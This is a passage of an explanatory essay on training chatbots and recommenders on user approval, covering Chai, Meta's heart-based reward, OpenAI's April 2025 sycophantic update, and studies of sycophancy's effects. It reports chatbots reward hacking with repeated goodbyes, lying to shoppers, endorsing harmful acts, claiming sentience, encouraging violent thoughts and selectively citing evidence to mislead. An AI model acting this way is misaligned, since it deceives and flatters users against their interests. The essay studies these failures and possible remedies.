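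When Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant, people refined their searches more to complete the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that counted searches in the first week could have mistaken the worse engine for the better one. Measuring retention would eventually have revealed the mistake, because people can easily switch search engines. Retention would be a less reliable measure for a social network that people stay on because of their friends.

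Firms have a practical reason to rely on measures of use, because broader measures hardly move. In a 2018 test, Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being. An internal document described such measures as often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. A team with two weeks to choose between two rankers will naturally look at watch time, because it responds within that period. This justifies using watch time as an early signal, but not calling an increase in it a gain for users.

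The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes a stricter standard, under which predictions of long-term value must rest on wishes that people have expressed rather than on ambiguous behaviour. Where people haven't set their own preferences, a platform can use the accounts they follow or their survey answers, and then predict how everyone else would answer. It could also ask small groups to deliberate at length about what the system should optimise, and apply their conclusions more widely. EASQ would partly meet this standard because its satisfaction network learns only from explicit answers, but PrefRec, as its designers trained it, would not.

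Readers' stated preferences are hard to use. The POPROX newsletter lets readers rate their interest in 14 news topics on a five-point scale and change the ratings at any time. Higley and colleagues found little published guidance on how to combine these ratings with clicks, and few standard accuracy measures that show whether the recommendations match the ratings. They still rely largely on reading the recommendations to see if they look right. They also worry that readers who get exactly the topics they request will miss news they ought to know about.

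The institute also recommends outside surveys of regret to check whether a platform is serving its users' long-term preferences. Such surveys would identify someone who was satisfied with each of fifty videos but regretted spending the evening watching them. The surveys would need to ask about the whole period of use and include people who have left the platform, since those who remain are likely to be more contented. They would also work better as a check if the platform didn't train its recommender on the answers, because a recommender trained on them could learn to reduce reported regret without improving users' evenings.

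## Chatbots trained on user approval, and rewards based on later outcomes

Unlike someone rating a video they have watched, a user rating a chatbot's advice about leaving a job hasn't left the job yet, and may not know for a year whether the advice was good. Developers want a reward they can collect immediately, so several have trained chatbots on users' taps and other behaviour during the conversation.

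### From a rating to a reward model

People cannot judge every reply a chatbot might write, so developers collect judgements on a sample of replies and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the judgement from the conversation so far and the reply. The judgement can be a paid rater's choice between two replies, a user's thumbs-up, or whether the user wrote back.

A developer can use the reward model in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts several replies and sends the one with the highest predicted score. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies more often.

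A user's approval at the end of a chat depends on what they believe by then, and the chatbot has been influencing those beliefs throughout the chat. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a shopping assistant that knows the features of three televisions when the customer doesn't. The customer wants 8K resolution, which none of the three has. *RLHS* sets utility at 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. If the purchase does meet it, utility is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. The ratings in this table are invented.

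| | Assistant claims one set has 8K | Assistant admits that none does |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat | 5 | 3 |
| What the customer does next | Buys the wrong set | Buys nothing |
| Utility | −1 | 0 |
| Rating after the outcome | 1 | 4 |

A reward model trained on the ratings in the first row teaches the assistant to lie. More ratings of the same kind would reinforce the lying, because customers give them before the television arrives. Similarly, the Harvard physics students who preferred the lecture rated it without knowing their test scores. The problem hardly arises when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, because they can see immediately whether it works.

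### Chai: longer chats and returning users

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained on conversations from the app. This early work used a small language model and was unusually open about its goal of making the chatbots engaging and keeping users coming back.

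The team tried several definitions of a good reply, including that the user kept chatting and that the user didn't press the button for a different reply. Each time, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The table compares three versions with the same chatbot without a reward model. Each version had its own group of new users, and retention is the share who used the app on day 30.

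| A reply is good if the user… | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| carries on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued chat produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding the absence of a complaint barely lengthened conversations but increased retention by about twice as much. The margins of error on retention are four to five points, so the size of this difference is uncertain. The difference is consistent with Facebook's experience that rare signs of displeasure can be very informative.

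Star ratings were less useful, partly because 84% of them were the maximum of four. A reward model that predicted four-star replies had no detectable effect on conversation length, while one that steered away from one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%. Length also depends on more than what the chatbot writes, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

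Irvine and colleagues treat long chats and return visits as signs that users enjoyed themselves. That is a reasonable guess for an entertainment app, but they didn't ask users whether the chats left them better off, and both measures would also rise if some people were chatting compulsively. The paper was published with a few results still marked "X%", so its smaller figures deserve some caution.

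### Meta: training on hearts

Meta tried a more explicit sign of approval. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this "love" reaction partly because it was associated with retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since contented users may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

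The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained a Llama language model using this reward and two others, helpfulness as judged by paid annotators (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts, and Meta gave each to a random group of users.

| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
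| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest weight raised the number of hearts by 28%. Replies became more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. So the chatbot started saying goodbye too often, sometimes several times in a row to someone who was still typing. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

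Both versions trained on heart reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Meta's reward pushed its chatbot to end conversations and Chai's reward for continued chat pushed its chatbot to prolong them, but neither reward depends on whether users got what they came for.

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both scores fell in their results. Their reward model was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. The 9.7% gain from the smaller weight could plausibly be anything from 1% to 19%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

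The reward model's average score predicted the change in hearts in live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. But Meta hadn't trained those versions directly to earn hearts, and a good predictor can fail once a chatbot is trained to maximise its score. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only among replies that already score highly for helpfulness, which should rule out a goodbye in the middle of a conversation.

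### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated chatbot validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

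OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights in a reward can be enough to make it favour flattery over honesty. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever the weight on thumbs ratings is above one third, even though the honest reply still scores higher on the main signal.

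OpenAI mostly missed the problem in its checks before the launch. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong. The users' response was much the same kind of evidence as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a fault in those ratings.

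OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so this was misspecification by the company's own standard, not a conflict of interest. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI calls its assessment early and says that other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, may also have contributed. Its account doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical one trained without the ratings.

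### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models in use in 2025. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Another test used statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. Among replies that took a clear position, 47% endorsed the act.

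In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Those given a sycophantic version ended up more convinced that they had been right than those given a non-sycophantic one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

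In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Part of the difference in results may have come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite, and some participants may have been right about their conflict. But people did prefer the chatbot that took their side, so a reward based on their ratings would favour it.

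Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a fairer comparison, a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. The outcomes differ from those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the result is a reason to suspect that the critic produced some of the earlier effect.

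The same team followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had no chatbot, while the others talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one every other day about personal matters. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. A developer who used any of these ratings as the reward would have chosen the sycophantic chatbot.

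Their satisfaction with real-world social contact was lower, though, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. The researchers think people found human company less satisfying by comparison, because they felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives. The effect is small, about 0.2 SD, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs replicating.

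In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one, typically because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

A chatbot can also win approval by acting like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly a Llama model was. They found a pattern in its internal activity that made it more inclined to joke, claim to have feelings and share things about itself. Adding this pattern while the model writes makes it friendlier, and subtracting it makes it more formal. They created five versions by multiplying the pattern by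 a number λ, from −1 (most formal) to +1 (friendliest).

They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows the difference between the friendly and formal versions. The first five rows are in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Friendly minus formal |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
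| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Developers usually collect ratings after a single session, when the friendly versions had their largest lead. Waiting four weeks would have cut that lead by 62%. If the lead had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions. Later ratings are therefore better, but even a month may be too early.

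People enjoyed the friendly versions less over time but grew more attached to them. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over time with every version, and faster with the friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a formal one, an estimated one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This estimate reflects a trend in people's ratings, not a diagnosis of dependence. The trial found no harm to health from friendliness, and an average effect on emotional health of more than about 0.05 SD in either direction is unlikely.

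Appeal and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the friendliest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. A developer who made such a model slightly friendlier to improve its ratings would also move it towards the level that produced the most attachment.

### Delusional conversations

The averages in that trial don't rule out serious harm to a few people. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the researchers' almost as well as the researchers' labels agreed with one another. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as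 sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

These logs can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers recruited many of the users from a support group and kept only logs with evidence of delusions. Romantic declarations and claims of sentience were more frequent in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues point out that these statements could be a cause or a result of the length.

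*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agreement alone could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. In the simulation, a user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she says which way she leans, and the chatbot reports one of two pieces of evidence. Each piece has a 60% chance of supporting the truth, so a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of whichever claim the reported piece supports. Once she has seen 12 more pieces for one claim than for the other, she is over 99% certain of it.

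A chatbot that never lies can still mislead her by always picking the piece of evidence that agrees with her, if there is one. When she leans towards the false claim, it can find true evidence for it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% if it picked at random. Some simulated users became almost certain of the false claim, and warning them that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Preventing false statements is therefore not enough in the model, but the model's user has no other source of information, and most people do.

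### Whether the reward is to blame

The trials show how sycophantic or friendly chatbots affect people, but not why chatbots behave that way. None of the researchers trained a chatbot on user approval. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. used written instructions to make their chatbots sycophantic, and Kirk et al. altered a model's internal activity.

Meta's experiment is the best causal evidence about the reward, because its three chatbots differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. It showed that rewarding approval made replies more cheerful and less helpful, but it didn't measure sycophancy or effects on users. OpenAI's account connects ratings with sycophancy, but several things changed at once. Training with simulated users had already made chatbots agree with extreme views, though researchers had designed those users to approve of agreement. There is some evidence for each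 step from reward to harm, but none of these studies followed a chatbot from training on approval to its effects on people.

Sycophancy could also have other sources. Developers train chatbots on example replies as well as ratings, and those examples may be agreeable. They also deliberately choose a chatbot's personality. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Approval training could explain that trend, but so could companies deciding that customers want a warmer product.

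### Rating a reply after its consequences

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to delay the rating until the rater has seen what the advice led to. Real consequences are slow and sometimes harmful, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates them:

1. The chatbot advises a user, who may be a person or a language model playing one.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
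3. Another language model, called the world model, simulates the result without seeing the conversation.
4. The rater sees the result and compares the advice with an alternative.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of advice more likely.

The researchers tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course selection, with language models as the users and raters. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered utility, which ended below zero in the shopping task. Training on hindsight ratings raised both, and utility ended above zero. When a user asked for an 8K television and none was available, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two sets qualified, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did. Hindsight training also improved outcomes and satisfaction for real participants in an online study.

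Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated future matter less than they seem to, because the chatbot's statements can't influence the simulation. In the television example, suppose the world model wrongly simulates a set with 8K in 10% of cases, at random, and gives those purchases a utility of 1. A false claim then scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8 on average, still worse than the 0 for admitting that no set qualifies. Lying would score higher only if the world model were wrong more than half the time.

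Consistent errors are more dangerous. If cheap televisions never break in the world model's simulations, the assistant will learn to recommend them, even if it says nothing false about them. The shopping task limits this risk because a table lists the features of every product. No such table exists for deciding whether to forgive a brother or move abroad. A simulation of those decisions would depend on a language model's assumptions about people's lives, and training would pass its mistakes on to the chatbot.

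### Rewarding a reply for the conversation it leads to

A chatbot can also give a poor reply because it looks only one turn ahead. A request for a speech gets an immediate draft, although a question about the audience would have led to a better one. *CollabLLM* (2025) addresses this with a multi-turn reward. A program simulates several ways in which the conversation could continue after a reply, scores each complete conversation, and averages the scores:

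reward for a reply = average of R(conversation so far + simulated continuation, given the user's goal)

Suppose three continuations after an immediate draft score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, while three after a question about the audience score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The question gets the average of its scores, 0.7, as its reward, and the draft gets 0.4, even if the user would have rated the draft higher at first. Meta's reward for hearts discouraged such questions.

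The designer still has to define R. Looking ahead helps if R measures how well the finished speech fits the user's purpose, but if R measures total approval or the number of messages, it gives the chatbot more ways to make the user dependent on it, much as planning further ahead made it worthwhile to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Simulated users who are more patient and cooperative than real people could also make asking questions look more effective than it is. The reward covers only the conversation, so a speech that both parties admired could still go badly at the wedding.

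### The case for a well-being mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through, or a coach that challenges the user. The chatbot would give a short reason whenever it disagreed, and the user could overrule it. For tasks such as coding and summarising, the researchers would keep training on immediate preferences.

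They describe three kinds of reward for such a mode, ordered from the fewest resources needed to the most. The first scores individual replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and could use the same kind of bonus that gives tutoring agents early feedback without changing their goal. The third compares whole conversations by later outcomes, such as whether people regretted what they did.

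One objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure and that following up with users would invade their privacy. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups can be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already optimise measures such as engagement without auditing their long-run effects. The noise is still a serious problem. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 6,300 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 SD in well-being between two chatbots. A large company could run such a study to choose between two models, but not to judge individual replies.

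Another objection is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues compare a good assistant to a parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy, which is a poor comparison for adult users. Their proposal is less paternalistic than that, because the user chooses the mode and can leave it. But a voluntary mode might mainly attract people who already welcome criticism. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic chatbot, and only a few per cent of users typically use the controls on a feed.

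Some people also have good reasons to want affirmation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a study of Reddit discussions, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. The posts can't show whether the support did them lasting good. Anderson and colleagues propose separating empathy from endorsement. A chatbot can tell someone that a quarrel sounds painful without saying that they were right to start it. A reward model trained on approval may not learn that distinction, because users may give both kinds of reply a thumbs-up.

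A developer might also prefer to change the chatbot's instructions rather than its training. When ChatGPT became sycophantic, OpenAI said that new instructions reduced much of the harm within hours, but the company still restored the old model. Anderson and colleagues expect instructions to keep conflicting with a model's learned tendency to seek approval. The April episode suggests that instructions can help quickly but can't adequately replace a better reward.

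### What developers say and what outsiders can check

The three companies describe their aims differently. Chai's researchers wanted engagement and retention. Meta's researchers presented hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction, alongside helpfulness and safety. OpenAI says it also considers whether replies follow its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

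Outsiders can't infer a chatbot's reward from its developer's published aims. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, but the training encouraged it. OpenAI has named some of its reward signals but hasn't given their weights. Meta's researchers published the weights for their experiment but removed the figures from a chart of live results. X has released the weights for its feed, so some disclosure is possible. A chatbot's reward weights would be less informative by themselves, because each one multiplies the output of a large reward model that outsiders would also need to examine.

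Outsiders can test a chatbot's behaviour more easily than its effects on users. Cheng and colleagues have released their questions, so anyone with access to a new chatbot can measure how often it sides with people whom others judged to be in the wrong. This test can detect sycophancy but doesn't identify its cause. Measuring effects on users requires knowing who used which version, how long they stayed and whether they came back, and only the company has that information.

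Anderson and colleagues want developers to disclose whether each mode optimises engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to repeat well-being tests after every major update. Outsiders could not verify much of the disclosure, but they could run many of the tests themselves. Routine testing for sycophancy would probably have exposed the problem with the April update before its release.
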